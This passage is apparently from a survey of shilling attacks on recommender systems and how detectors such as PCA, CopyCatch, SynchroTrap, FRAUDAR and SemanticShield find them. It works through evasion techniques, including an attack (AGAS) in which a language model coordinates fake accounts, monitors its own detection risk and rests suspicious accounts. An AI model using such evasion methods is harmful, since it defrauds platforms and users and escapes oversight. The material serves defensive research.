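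Recall also doesn't measure how much damage the missed profiles do. Williams therefore removed the flagged accounts and measured the prediction shift, using short profiles (3% filler size). Without a defence, an attack size of 5% raised predictions for the target by about 1.4 points. An earlier detection algorithm from Chirita and colleagues at least halved the effect of small average attacks. The classifier outperformed that algorithm against random and average attacks, except at the largest sizes. Against segment attacks, it did worse at small sizes, but it nearly eliminated the shift from an attack size of 3% up until attacks became very large.

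Williams also trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, to identify the type of attack. It labelled 97.38% of profiles correctly, and most of its mistakes were between random and bandwagon attacks. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because only 10.5% of the profiles were fake, so labelling every profile genuine would have been right 89.5% of the time. Williams also measured it by repeatedly splitting the training data into parts for learning and testing. He had avoided this method for the main classifier because the same target film would appear in both parts.

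Later supervised detectors kept most of these features but combined them differently. Sundar and colleagues describe one that trains several classifiers and then another to combine their outputs, which reduces the errors the classifiers share. Another detector copes with the small number of fakes in the training data by using AdaBoost, which repeatedly gives more weight to the examples it has misclassified. This detector also adds features based on how many unpopular items a profile includes, which fits the idea that random fillers help expose fakes.

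All these classifiers need labelled fakes, and operators rarely have many. Researchers usually generate them with the same recipes they use in the test, so high recall mainly shows that a detector can recognize a recipe it was trained on. Sundar and colleagues say recent work has relied more on methods that don't need labels because labels are scarce. Williams argued that detecting known attacks is still worthwhile, because attackers who abandon the most effective recipes will need more accounts for the same effect. Whether they will depends on how much effectiveness they lose by disguising their profiles.

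### Why most flagged accounts can be honest

When fake profiles are rare, a detector with a false positive rate of only 1% can still flag more honest raters than fakes. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 raters, of whom 1,000 are fake, and its detector has a recall of 90%. The detector correctly flags 900 fakes, but it also flags 1% of the 999,000 honest raters, which is 9,990 people. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged accounts are fake, so the detector's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 8%.

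At the false positive rate of about 3% that Williams found on data without an attack, the detector would flag almost 30,000 honest raters, and about 3% of its flags would be correct. The rate would have to fall to 0.09%, or about one honest rater in 1,100, for half the flags to be correct.

The problem appears even in Williams's small data set. With 943 users, a detector with a 3% false positive rate would flag about 28 honest people, while an attack size of 1% adds only nine fakes. Even if the detector caught all nine, about three-quarters of the accounts it flagged would be honest. Williams had reported precision in earlier work but switched to *specificity*, the share of honest users whom the detector does not flag, because he wanted to know how many genuine profiles the recommender would lose. But readers can't work out precision from 97% specificity without also knowing how common fake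 accounts are.

The harm from wrongly flagging real users depends on what the operator does with flagged accounts. Williams stopped using their ratings to make predictions for other users. This raised the recommender's mean absolute error from 0.7742 to 0.7772, which was not a statistically significant difference. In the larger example, an operator who closed the accounts instead would lose thousands of real customers.

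Even quietly ignoring real users does harm that the average error may not show. Williams points out that collaborative filtering is valuable partly because it can match people with unusual tastes to others who share them. A detector is most likely to mistake these users for attackers, since RDMA is high for anyone who strongly disagrees with the majority about obscure films. If the detector removes 3% of profiles and most belong to such people, the remaining users with similar tastes lose their best neighbours, but there may be too few of them to change the average error.

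A second check could help greatly if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Another detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, applied to the 10,890 flagged accounts, would leave 810 fakes and about 100 honest users, a precision of 89%. In practice, another feature based on disagreement would probably flag many of the same eccentric people. A different kind of evidence is more useful. Williams suggests looking at timing, since an account that enters 100 ratings in a minute is almost certainly automated, and at whether many suspicious profiles share a target. Nine hundred fake accounts promoting one book all rate that book, whereas honest readers with unusual tastes are likely to disagree with the majority about many different books.

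## Can coordinated accounts be found as a group, without labelled examples?

An attacker can give one fake profile believable ratings, but most attacks use many profiles, and these have to share at least a target item. A detector can look for what the profiles share by comparing accounts. Such detectors are usually *unsupervised*, meaning they don't learn from labelled fakes. This matters because, as Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues explain in *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks*, a detector trained on labelled attacks can't find the ones that the operator missed while labelling.

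### Accounts that have little in common with real users

Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, objected that existing detectors had low precision and needed a lot of training data, and proposed two statistical alternatives. The better known, which Mehta developed further with Nejdl, uses *principal component analysis* (PCA), a standard way to summarize a large table by the few patterns that explain most of its variation. It has four steps:

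1. Standardize each profile. Subtract the user's mean from every rating and divide by the standard deviation of that user's ratings. Blank cells count as 0.
2. Calculate the covariance between every two users, cov(u, v) = Σ z(u, i) × z(v, i) ÷ number of items, where z(u, i) is user u's standardized rating of item i. Only items that both have rated add anything to the sum.
3. Find the principal components of the resulting table. Each component gives every user a *loading*, which measures how strongly that user follows the pattern.
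4. Add up the squares of each user's loadings on the first few components, and flag the users with the smallest totals.

Real users tend to have positive covariances with one another because they have rated many of the same popular films and often agree about them. A fake profile with randomly chosen fillers shares few items with any real user, so its covariances with real users are usually small.

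Suppose four real users and two fakes each have a variance of 1. The covariance is 0.5 between any two real users, 0.3 between the two fakes, and 0.05 between a real user and a fake. Each real user then has a loading of 0.50 on the first principal component, and each fake has a loading of 0.08. The squared loadings are 0.25 and 0.007, so the fakes rank last.

The second component in this example, however, consists almost entirely of the two fakes, and including it would move them from the bottom of the ranking to the top. In real data, the leading components normally reflect differences in taste among hundreds of genuine users, but a large group of very similar fakes could dominate one. PCA therefore depends on the fakes having little in common with real users, and it can fail if the fakes are too similar to each other. An attacker can also choose popular fillers to increase the fakes' covariance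 with real users.

Mehta reports high accuracy, but the method only ranks users, and the operator has to decide how many to flag. If 20 of 1,000 accounts are fake and the operator flags 50, at least 30 honest users are flagged even when the ranking is perfect. If the operator flags 10, at least half the fakes go undetected. Unlike researchers who add the fakes themselves, a real operator doesn't know how many there are, and PCA produces a bottom 50 even when there is no attack. Later researchers tried to remove the need to estimate the number of fakes by running PCA before and after adding random noise to the ratings.

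UnRAP, which Bryan, O'Mahony and Cunningham introduced in *Unsupervised Retrieval of Attack Profiles in Collaborative Recommender Systems* (2008), uses a score from *biclustering*, the search for groups of rows and columns that follow the same pattern:

score(u) = Σ (rating(u, i) − mean(i) − mean(u) + overall mean)² ÷ Σ (rating(u, i) − mean(u))²

The numerator measures what remains of a user's ratings after allowing for how good the items are and how generous the user is. Suppose three films average 4.2, 3.0 and 3.6, and the overall mean is 3.6. Someone who rates them 5, 3 and 4 scores 0.16, while someone who gives the same ratings in the order 3, 5 and 4 scores 2.56. UnRAP takes the accounts with the highest scores, finds the item on which they differ most from everyone else, and keeps the accounts that gave this suspected target an extreme rating.

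Lee and Zhu (2012), in *Shilling Attack Detection*, searched more directly for a group. They focused on filler ratings, used multidimensional scaling to map similar profiles near one another, and then clustered the profiles to separate the attackers.

### Starting from the item

Like the TMF feature, UnRAP's last step relies on *target concentration*, the overlap in accounts' suspected targets. The same overlap is more suspicious for an obscure item than for a popular one. Suppose 60 out of 100 high-scoring accounts gave the same film a 5. If only 2% of all users have rated the film and a fifth of them gave it a 5, we would expect fewer than one of the 100 accounts to have done so by chance. But if half of all users have rated it and 40% of those gave it a 5, we would expect about 20.

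A detector can also start with items rather than accounts, by tracking each item's ratings over time. Bhaumik, Williams and colleagues tested this approach in *Securing Collaborative Filtering Against Malicious Attacks Through Anomaly Detection* (2006) and found that it could be quite successful at identifying which items were attacked and when. A simple version flags an item if its average rating this week differs from its usual average by more than three standard errors.

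Suppose a film gets 15 ratings a week, usually with an average of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.1. If an attacker adds ten 5s in one week, that week's average rises to 3.8, above the limit of 3.66 for 25 ratings. If the attacker instead adds two a week for five weeks, each weekly average is about 3.2, which doesn't trigger the alarm because the limit for 17 ratings is 3.8. Even the faster attack can go undetected on a popular film. With 190 real ratings in the week, ten fakes raise the average only to 3.1, below the limit of 3.23.

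The method therefore assumes that a campaign is short and large relative to the item's normal traffic. It also raises an alarm when a film wins an award or its sequel comes out and fans rush to rate it. An alarm gives the operator a reason to examine the accounts behind the ratings, but not enough reason to remove them.

### Accounts that keep turning up together

A rush of ratings for one item is common, but it's much less common for the same accounts to appear together in several rushes. Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) used this in *CopyCatch* to find false Likes on Facebook Pages. They reasoned that Facebook's other defences make accounts hard to obtain, so someone who sells Likes has to use the same accounts for many customers.

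CopyCatch searches for groups of at least n accounts that liked the same m Pages, with the Likes for each Page falling inside a short window. Each Page has its own window, so accounts that promoted one Page together in January and another in July still match. In practice, an account only has to match a fixed fraction of the Pages.

Checking every combination of accounts and Pages would take far too long, so the algorithm starts from a randomly chosen Like and gathers the accounts that liked the same Page at about the same time. It finds other Pages that many of these accounts also liked close together in time, drops the accounts that don't fit, adjusts the time windows, and repeats. Facebook runs this from thousands of starting points at once. In the first rounds the algorithm often finds so many accounts that it has to sample them, because liking a single Page at the same time as other people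 is ordinary behaviour.

Beutel and colleagues illustrate the effect with limits of 20 accounts, five Pages and one week. Facebook uses different limits, which it keeps secret. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 accounts and 100 Pages to promote. All the accounts can like the first four Pages, but only 19 can then like each of the other 96 in the same week. The attacker gets 5,824 Likes instead of 100,000.

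This calculation assumes that the attacker deals with one Page at a time, using as many accounts as possible. A cleverer attacker could instead have each account like 30 Pages chosen at random. That would add 30,000 Likes, yet on average only about two accounts would have liked all five Pages in any given set. The looser matching that CopyCatch uses in practice would detect some of these attacks. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that finding the attacker's best strategy is an extension of a mathematical problem that has been open since 1951.

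Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch caught in February 2013, and concluded that all 22 had used deceptive means. This is good evidence of high precision, though the sample is small. If one group in ten were innocent, a sample of 22 would still contain no innocent groups about 10% of the time. Five of the groups consisted of fake accounts. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions, and most of the others from stolen passwords or malware. The hijacked accounts belonged to real people who may not have known about the Likes, so an identity check at signup would not have stopped these attacks.

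CopyCatch's misses are harder to measure. In repeated runs on 3.3 billion Likes, on average only 13% of the users caught after the eleventh run were new, which suggests it had found most of the groups matching its definition. No run would catch fraud outside that definition. When Beutel and colleagues planted attacks in synthetic data, a single run caught nearly all the accounts in large attacks and flagged no innocent ones, but it often missed groups that barely met the minimum size.

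### Looser matches across a whole network

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which handles both actions a Facebook user can take only once, such as liking a particular Page, and actions they can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. Two actions match if they happen within a set time, such as an hour, and involve the same target or the same internet address. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matches divided by the total number of actions, with each matched pair counted once. If one account performs ten actions, another performs twelve, and eight match, the similarity is 8 ÷ (10 + 12 − 8), or about 0.57.

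SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a chosen threshold and treats each connected set as a group. Cao and colleagues expected attackers to act together because attackers rent machines by the hour and have customers with deadlines. The table shows what SynchroTrap caught on Facebook and Instagram in August 2013. Security staff estimated its precision by inspecting random samples.

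| Action | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision | Accounts that other detectors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 555,000 |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 523,000 |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | No other detector |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | No other detector |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 552,000 |

These results are impressive for a system that needs no labelled attacks, but part of the precision comes from excluding small groups. Facebook's security team discarded groups of fewer than about 200 accounts, because above that size almost every member was malicious. That cutoff would have excluded even the largest of Lam and Riedl's attacks, which used 100 bots.

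Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how many accounts can act on one target without detection, even if the attacker owns an unlimited number. The limit is the number of ways to choose half of the matching windows in the period that SynchroTrap examines. A week of one-hour windows has 168 of them, which gives a limit of about 10⁴⁹ accounts, far too many to constrain a real attacker. The practical obstacle is the need to spread actions over more time and more machines.

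### Dense blocks and camouflage

*FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) searches for a set of accounts and items with unusually many ratings between them, without using timing. It scores a set by adding up the weights of the ratings inside it and dividing by the number of accounts and items. Each rating has a weight of 1 ÷ log(d + 5), where d is the number of ratings the item has received, so ratings of popular items count for less.

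The algorithm starts with every account and item and repeatedly removes whichever one contributes the least weight to what remains. Once it has removed everything, it returns the set that scored highest along the way. Hooi and colleagues prove that this set scores at least half as much as the best possible one.

An attacker can dilute per-account features, such as average disagreement with other users, by adding unremarkable ratings, but those ratings don't lower this score. Suppose 50 accounts all rate the same 20 items. With equal weights, the block has 1,000 ratings and 70 members (50 accounts and 20 items), so its score is 14.3. If every account then rates 200 bestsellers as camouflage, the score stays at 14.3 because those ratings fall outside the block. The weights inside the block don't change either, because they depend only on how many ratings its own items have.

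The guarantee also limits how much fraud can stay hidden. If FRAUDAR's set has a score of g, no set in the data can score more than 2g. For a fraudulent block of a accounts and b items, this means

hidden ratings ≤ 2 × (a + b) × g × log(a ÷ λ + 5)

where λ is the smallest share of any target's ratings that come from the fake accounts. On a set of TripAdvisor reviews, with λ at one half, 50 accounts promoting between 100 and 1,000 products could fill less than 2% of the possible pairs without detection. That is less than one fake review per product on average.

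The limit is strict because the attacker has many targets. If 50 accounts instead share a single target and otherwise rate random filler items, they and the target form a block of 51 members with 50 ratings. With equal weights, the block's score is below 1. The whole TripAdvisor dataset has 90,000 reviews for 84,000 users and products, which gives a score of about 1.07. A standard shilling attack on one item is therefore less dense than ordinary activity, so FRAUDAR does not find it. Hooi and colleagues note that fraud is unlikely to stand out if it is much sparser than the densest normal blocks.

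FRAUDAR was tested on Amazon reviews, with 200 fake accounts and 200 target products planted among 2,000 of each. Its F-measure, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.95 once each fake account reviewed about eight of the targets, with or without camouflage. An earlier method, SpokEn, reached 0.9 only when the fake accounts reviewed more of the targets and used no camouflage.

FRAUDAR also found a dense block of accounts in a 2009 copy of Twitter with 41.7 million users. The block contained 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts that they followed, with 68% of all possible links between the two groups present. People who didn't know which accounts FRAUDAR had flagged then examined samples. They classed 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts they sampled as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of unflagged accounts with similar follower counts. This is clear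 evidence that the block contained fraud, but the status of many members remains uncertain. Some may have been fakes without visible signs, and others may have been real people who followed back everyone who followed them.

*HoloScope* (2017) uses both dense blocks and sudden spikes in activity to detect fraud. It identified labelled fraud on the Chinese microblog service Sina Weibo more accurately than competing methods.

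### Groups of reviewers and genuine crowds

Mukherjee, Liu and Glance, in *Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews* (2012), looked for much smaller groups. They first found sets of people who had repeatedly reviewed the same products, then ranked these groups by signs of collusion, such as reviews posted close together, similar ratings and similar wording, and by the relationships among groups, reviewers and products. The wording is evidence that ratings alone don't provide. Mukherjee and colleagues were surprised to find that people could label fake groups much more easily than single fake reviews. It is easier to suspect coordination when five people praise the same four unrelated products in similar words than when one person writes an enthusiastic review.

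The word "unrelated" matters because genuine crowds also overlap. Christos Faloutsos, who worked on both CopyCatch and FRAUDAR, told the Pittsburgh radio station WESA that a million people may follow a few celebrities, but it's nearly impossible for 1,000 people to follow exactly the same hundred targets. That is plausible for Twitter accounts but less so for a music service, where 1,000 devoted fans might well have rated the same hundred songs by one singer. If the singer releases an album with five or more songs and the fans rate them all that night, they meet the illustrative CopyCatch limits of 20 accounts, five items and one week. An operator could reduce such mistakes by counting an album as one item or by requiring matches across different artists.

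Shared internet addresses cause a similar problem. Cao and colleagues found a few addresses that more than 100,000 people used to log in to Facebook in a single day. Because the method links similar pairs, two accounts that don't resemble each other can also land in the same group if a third account resembles both. To limit the harm, Facebook cancelled only actions that matched at least one action by every other account in the group. It also asked flagged users to pass a CAPTCHA, so that a wrongly flagged fan could continue with little inconvenience. But a paid human rater can pass a CAPTCHA too, and in each application, 5% to 15% of the accounts that SynchroTrap caught were caught again.

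## Which detectors survive attackers who adapt?

The designers of the standard attacks wanted to shift recommendations, not to evade detection. Someone who has read the detection research can keep the ratings that have this effect and change the ones that make the profile detectable. Sundar and colleagues call these *obfuscated* attacks and say the disguise may slightly weaken an attack, which is still better for the attacker than losing the accounts. How much the attack weakens depends on which signal the attacker wants to remove.

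### Small changes to the ratings

*Noise injection* adds a random amount to the ratings in some fake profiles. This defeats features such as filler mean variance, which detects average attacks because their filler ratings are too close to each item's average. In the earlier example, the fake profile had a variance of 0.04 and the honest user had 0.25. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would add about 0.25 to the fake profile's variance, raising it to 0.29, and the feature would no longer separate the two.

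In *user shifting*, the attacker raises or lowers the fake accounts' ratings of some items, choosing different items for different groups of fakes. This makes the fakes less alike, which weakens features that compare an account with its nearest neighbours.

*Target shifting* gives the target item a 4 instead of a 5 in a push attack, or a 2 instead of a 1 in a nuke attack. A detector that looks for the target among a profile's top-rated items will test the wrong item. But this disguise can weaken the attack in a user-based recommender. In the earlier example, three fakes rated the target 1.4 points above their own mean and raised a prediction from 2 to 3.6. If they give it a 4 instead, their rating is only 0.4 points above their mean and the prediction reaches 2.93, so the attacker loses about two-fifths of the increase. Extra accounts can't fully make up for this, because the prediction can't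 exceed 3.4.

Attackers can also split their fake accounts equally among the random, average, bandwagon and segment recipes, so a detector that knows only one recipe might miss most of them. But all of these accounts still rate the same target, as do those using the other disguises above.

### Popular fillers

The *average-over-popular* attack is an average attack that picks its fillers only from the most popular items. This leaves out the obscure films that help RDMA and its variants detect randomly chosen fillers.

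Popular fillers also weaken detection by principal component analysis (PCA), which flags accounts that have little in common with real users. In the earlier PCA example, the covariance between a fake and a real user was 0.05, and the squared loadings were 0.007 for fakes and 0.25 for real users. If popular fillers raise that covariance to 0.4 and nothing else changes, the squared loadings become 0.13 for fakes and 0.18 for real users. The fakes still rank last in this simplified example, but real users differ from one another, and many would probably rank below the fakes.

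The disguise need not weaken the attack much, because popular fillers, like the bestsellers in a bandwagon attack, give the fake profiles items in common with many real users. *Supervised approach for detecting average over popular items attack* reports that existing detectors handled standard attacks well but performed badly on this one, and proposes a classifier trained to detect it. Defenders usually respond to a new attack by retraining the detector, but they need examples of the attack to do so, so the attacker gets at least one campaign before the defence adjusts.

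In a 2009 paper for the RecSys session on privacy and security, Cheng and Hurley described another way to evade PCA detection. They argued that some recommenders had looked robust only because nobody had designed an attack for their particular weaknesses. Their attack used fake profiles with low similarity to one another, whereas PCA detection had relied on fakes being highly correlated. They reported that an attacker could easily hide these profiles from PCA and that the attack remained effective. Hurley, Cheng and Zhang also presented a statistical detector in the same session.

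### Profiles that a program designs

Later attacks used an algorithm to choose the fake ratings instead of following a fixed recipe. PGA (Bo Li and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the attacker knows how the recommender works, and calculates which changes to the fake ratings would help the target most. AUSH (2020) uses a *generative adversarial network*, in which one model produces fake profiles and another is trained to tell them from real ones. PoisonRec (2020) uses reinforcement learning. It tries actions, observes whether the target rises, and repeats what works, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the recommender works.

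In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran all three attacks against the same matrix factorization model on the smaller MovieLens data set. With no attack, an unpopular target item appeared in the top ten recommendations for 0.18% of test users. A bandwagon attack raised this to 0.62%, AUSH to 1.06%, PGA to 1.15% and PoisonRec to 1.34%.

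These attacks improved more in effectiveness than in stealth. In the same study, a 2007 classifier by Williams, Mobasher and Burke still found 92% of PoisonRec's fake profiles. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that AUSH often generates repetitive profiles, a common failure of adversarial networks. The generator keeps producing one kind of profile that gets past the network it trains against, so a detector that compares accounts can find the copies.

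### Fakes that are too typical

Qiao and colleagues designed their own attack, DLDA, to avoid this. It generates fake profiles with a *diffusion model*, the kind of program behind many image generators, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a realistic profile remains. An extra training term pushes the fakes apart so that they don't form a cluster. DLDA also varies the number of items in each profile, which removes the clue that probably inflated the score for profile length in Williams's tests.

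The DLDA attack was tested on five recommenders, with fakes equal to 1% of real users. One of the five was LightGCN, which learns from the graph of users and items. On the smaller MovieLens data set, DLDA raised LightGCN's top-50 hit ratio for unpopular targets from 1.0% to 2.2%, while the best earlier attack reached 1.8%. On the other four recommenders, DLDA beat the best earlier attack by only about 1% to 5% in relative terms.

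The evidence of stealth is weaker. Qiao and colleagues give average scores on several anomaly measures but no detection rates, and they did not train a detector on DLDA's profiles. One measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a profile lies from the average user, allowing for the normal spread. The fake profiles were closer to the average user than real ones were (a mean distance of 1.13 versus 1.63), and their distances varied much less (a variance of 0.029 versus 0.345).

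A detector that searches for outliers will miss such accounts. Searching for suspiciously average accounts instead probably wouldn't work either if the detector used only this measure. If the real distances follow a bell curve, about three in ten real users lie in the same range as nearly all the fakes, so the detector would flag about 300 real people along with nine fakes.

The measure becomes more useful after something else has narrowed the search, and DLDA leaves an obvious place to start, because every fake rates all five target items positively. If each target were an obscure film that 1% of users had rated, and users rated the films independently, the chance that an honest user had rated all five would be one in ten billion. Real tastes aren't independent, but nine accounts that had all rated the same five obscure films would still be strange. FRAUDAR, the search for dense blocks,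 wouldn't find them. With equal weights, the block would score 3.2 (45 ratings divided by 14 accounts and films), while the whole data set scores about 23. A search for rare combinations of items might find them, but Qiao and colleagues did not test one.

### Promotion through a second item

An attacker can also hide by using very few accounts. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to promote a target item with fake accounts equal to 0.1% or 0.05% of users instead of the usual 1%. They first choose a *trigger item* that is easy to recommend to the intended audience. The fake profiles promote the trigger and also include the target, so the recommender learns to associate the two and the target benefits from the trigger's appeal.

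On Amazon book data with about 22,000 users, ten fake accounts put the target in the top 20 for 1.14% of a group of users with similar tastes. Without the attack, it was in nobody's top 20 in that group, and an attack that Tang and colleagues published in 2020 had no effect with the same number of accounts. But the ten accounts seem to have reached only about twelve people, since the group's hit ratios are all multiples of about 0.095%, which suggests it had about 1,050 members.

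Mao and colleagues tested a detector called Catch the Black Sheep, which starts from suspicious actions and spreads the suspicion through the network of users and items. They measured its *AUC*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake user a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5. This detector's AUC was at most 0.22, so it usually gave fake users lower suspicion scores than real ones.

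A score that is reliably wrong is still useful, because an operator who reversed it would get an AUC of at least 0.78 on this attack. But the reversed detector would flag the most ordinary customers and miss the attacks the original was built to find, so the operator would have to know which attack was under way to choose between the two.

Mao and colleagues also built a detector for the trace their method leaves, an unusual pattern of items appearing together. The detector isn't told which two items the attacker has linked. When every fake profile contained both items, the detector had an AUC of 0.72 and the attack had a hit ratio of 0.74%. When only 30% of the profiles contained both, the AUC fell to 0.61, almost the same as for Tang and colleagues' attack, and the hit ratio fell to 0.40%. Making the pattern harder to detect therefore reduced the attack's effect by almost half. Researchers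 have rarely measured how much an attack weakens when it hides from a particular signal.

The drawback of disguising the fake accounts is less reliable than it looks. At 50% the AUC was 0.72 again. With only five fake accounts, some disguised versions worked better than the original, probably because so few profiles make the results noisy. Even an AUC of 0.72 is not much use by itself, because about 6,000 of the 22,000 real users would look more suspicious than a typical fake.

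### A group that adjusts as it goes

In all these attacks, the fake profiles are finished before the campaign starts. Nguyen and colleagues' own attack, AGAS, instead builds them over 18 rounds. In each round, a language model coordinates the fake accounts by assigning each one a role: explore, rate ordinary items as cover, promote the target, or do nothing. The model has no information about the recommender's internals, but it can see what the site recommends to the fake accounts.

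The attacker in AGAS also runs its own detector, which tracks how far each account's ratings are from the items' averages, how often it gives extreme ratings, and how much its items overlap with those of the other fakes. Defenders use similar features. When an account starts to look risky, the coordinator stops using it for a while and switches to a less suspicious one. It also watches for signs that the site is ignoring the fakes' ratings, so quietly discarding a suspect's ratings, as Williams did, may warn the attacker.

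The table shows the share of fake profiles that each of five detectors found on the smaller MovieLens data set. AgentSA gives each fake account its own language model agent, and AgentAttack has a language model choose from profiles that older attacks generated.

| Detector | PoisonRec | AgentSA | AgentAttack | AGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile features (BaseDetect) | 92% | 91% | 89% | 35% |
| Graph neighbourhoods (DHAGCN) | 91% | 90% | 88% | 33% |
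| PCA | 79% | 78% | 76% | 30% |
| Groups (GAGE) | 63% | 91% | 76% | 31% |
| Groups (MD-CBA) | 62% | 91% | 74% | 30% |

Using a language model doesn't automatically make an attacker's accounts look like different people. AgentSA's agents write their profiles separately but follow the same instructions, and the two group detectors found about nine in ten of them.

AGAS evaded all five detectors much more often, without losing effectiveness. Against matrix factorization, it put an unpopular target in the top ten for 4.0% of users, nearly three times the rate of the next best attack. It is unclear how much of that lead comes from coordination, because the gap was smaller in a separate comparison where all three agent attacks used Claude Opus 4.5. There, AGAS reached 4.2% and the other two reached 3.4% and 3.5%.

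The detection figures are also hard to reconcile with the attack sizes that Nguyen and colleagues describe. The profile-feature detector had an accuracy of only 38.5% on AGAS, with a precision of 36%. In the largest attack they describe, fakes make up 3% of the accounts, so a detector that flagged nobody would be about 97% accurate. The published figures imply that nearly half the accounts in the test were fake, and that the detector flagged about 58% of the honest users but only 35% of the fakes. The same calculation for PoisonRec implies that about a third of the accounts were fake. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain the difference or say whether they retrained the detectors on profiles from AGAS.

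The results are therefore good evidence that a detector can fail badly when an attack adjusts to avoid its features, but they give little reason to think that AGAS profiles can't be told from real ones. A detector that flags honest users more often than fakes has still found a difference between them, and a retrained version might use that difference correctly.

### Whether the items make sense together

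Most detectors treat items as numbered columns. A person reading the list of films might notice, for example, that a profile mixes toddlers' cartoons, war documentaries and erotic thrillers for no apparent reason, which the ratings don't show. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to make this kind of judgement.

Li and colleagues' system first selects accounts that are unusually similar to another account or that have rated too many unpopular items. A language model then reads the titles and descriptions of the items in each selected profile and decides whether a real person would plausibly have chosen them. Li and colleagues began with Llama 3, a general model with 70 billion parameters, and then trained a model with 1.5 billion. They rewarded it for correct answers and penalized it most for missing a fake.

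They tested six attacks on recommenders for films, news articles and clothing, with fake users equal to 1% of real users. The table averages the results over the attacks.

| Data | Llama 3: fakes found | Llama 3: real users flagged | SemanticShield: fakes found | SemanticShield: real users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 92.7% | 0.72% | 100% | 0.07% |
| News | 86.1% | 0.97% | 99.4% | 0.24% |
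| Clothing | 91.6% | 2.29% | 99.7% | 0.51% |

The false positive rates are the more impressive results in this table. At this attack size, about 93% of the accounts SemanticShield flagged in the film data would be fake, and about 66% in the clothing data. If only one account in a thousand were fake, those figures would fall to about 59% and 16%, so an operator would still need another check before closing accounts.

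The small model was trained on the same six attack methods used in the test, so Li and colleagues also tried it on two it had not seen, GOAT and FedRecAttack. It found between 96.7% and 100% of those fakes. The untrained Llama model also found most fakes without any examples. Both results suggest that the signs of a fake aren't specific to one attack method. The attacks choose items for their effect on the recommender's calculations, and the resulting lists don't look like a real person's taste.

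But none of these attackers was trying to produce a list that made sense. An attacker who wanted to could run the same kind of audit before submitting a profile. The difficulty would depend on the target. Someone promoting a horror film to horror fans already wants profiles full of horror films, so making them coherent might take little extra effort. IndirectAD may require profiles that combine a trigger item with an unrelated target, and it should be harder to explain why the same person bought both. Li and colleagues didn't test IndirectAD or AGAS, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't test SemanticShield.

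The first stage is probably the easier one to beat, because an account that passes both filters counts as genuine and never reaches the language model. Attackers might get past the filters with profiles that have low similarity to one another and contain only popular items. Researchers had developed both disguises by the mid-2010s. An operator could send every account to the model instead, but that would take more computing and would probably flag more real people, such as families who share an account.

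The two studies also show that an operator can learn little from a single detection rate. Both tested some of the same detectors against PoisonRec, on the MovieLens data set with about a million ratings. PCA found 75% of the fakes in Nguyen and colleagues' test and none in Li and colleagues' test. A group detector, which the two studies call by different names, found 60% in Nguyen's test and 100% in Li's. Differences in the number of targets, the attack size or the detector's settings may explain this, but an operator couldn't know which result to expect.

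### Which signals held up

The table sorts the signals by how much an attack weakens when attackers remove them. "Cheaply" means that the attack lost little or no effect in the available tests or, where nobody measured the loss, that there is no clear reason to expect a large one.

| Signal | How an attacker removes it | Cost to the attacker | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler ratings too close to the average | Add noise | A slight loss of effect | Broken cheaply |
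| Unusual or identical profile lengths | Vary the number of items | None expected | Broken cheaply |
| Many obscure fillers | Choose popular fillers | Probably little | Broken cheaply |
| Fakes that resemble one another | Make the profiles diverse | Still effective, according to Cheng and Hurley | Broken cheaply |
| Distance from typical users | Generate very typical profiles | None in DLDA's tests, but the fakes are too uniform | Broken cheaply |
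| Activity at the same time | Spread it over rounds and rest some accounts | Time, which is almost free in a simulation | Broken cheaply in simulation |
| An extreme rating for the target | Rate it one point less extremely | About two-fifths of the shift in the worked example | Broken at a cost in effect |
| Unusual pairs of items | Put the pair in fewer profiles | Almost half the hit ratio in one test of IndirectAD | Broken at a cost in effect |
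| Several accounts sharing obscure targets | Have fewer accounts rate each target | Not measured separately | Still informative, mainly for items with few ratings |
| Items that make no sense together | Choose a coherent list | Unknown, and probably low if the target suits the audience | Still informative, but untested against an attacker who tries to avoid it |

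## Which recommender algorithms resist fake profiles that go undetected?

Since some fake profiles will get past any detector, operators also need algorithms that give nearly the same recommendations when some of the ratings are false. Such a *robust recommender* limits how far unusual ratings can move a prediction, whoever entered them, so it doesn't need to identify the fake profiles. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, point out that demanding a credit card number from every user instead would intrude on privacy and drive people away from services that sell nothing.

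Robustness is easy to achieve if accuracy doesn't matter. A recommender that predicts a 3 for every item can't be manipulated, but its predictions are useless. A robust method therefore has to limit how far an attack moves its predictions and still predict accurately when there is no attack.

### Giving less weight to large errors

In matrix factorization, training chooses each user's list of numbers, p(u), and each item's list, q(i), to minimize

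Σ (rating(u, i) − p(u) · q(i))² + λ × (Σ |p(u)|² + Σ |q(i)|²)

The first sum is over the ratings in the table, and p(u) · q(i) is the predicted rating. The second part, weighted by a small constant λ, penalizes extreme numbers that would fit a few quirks in the data.

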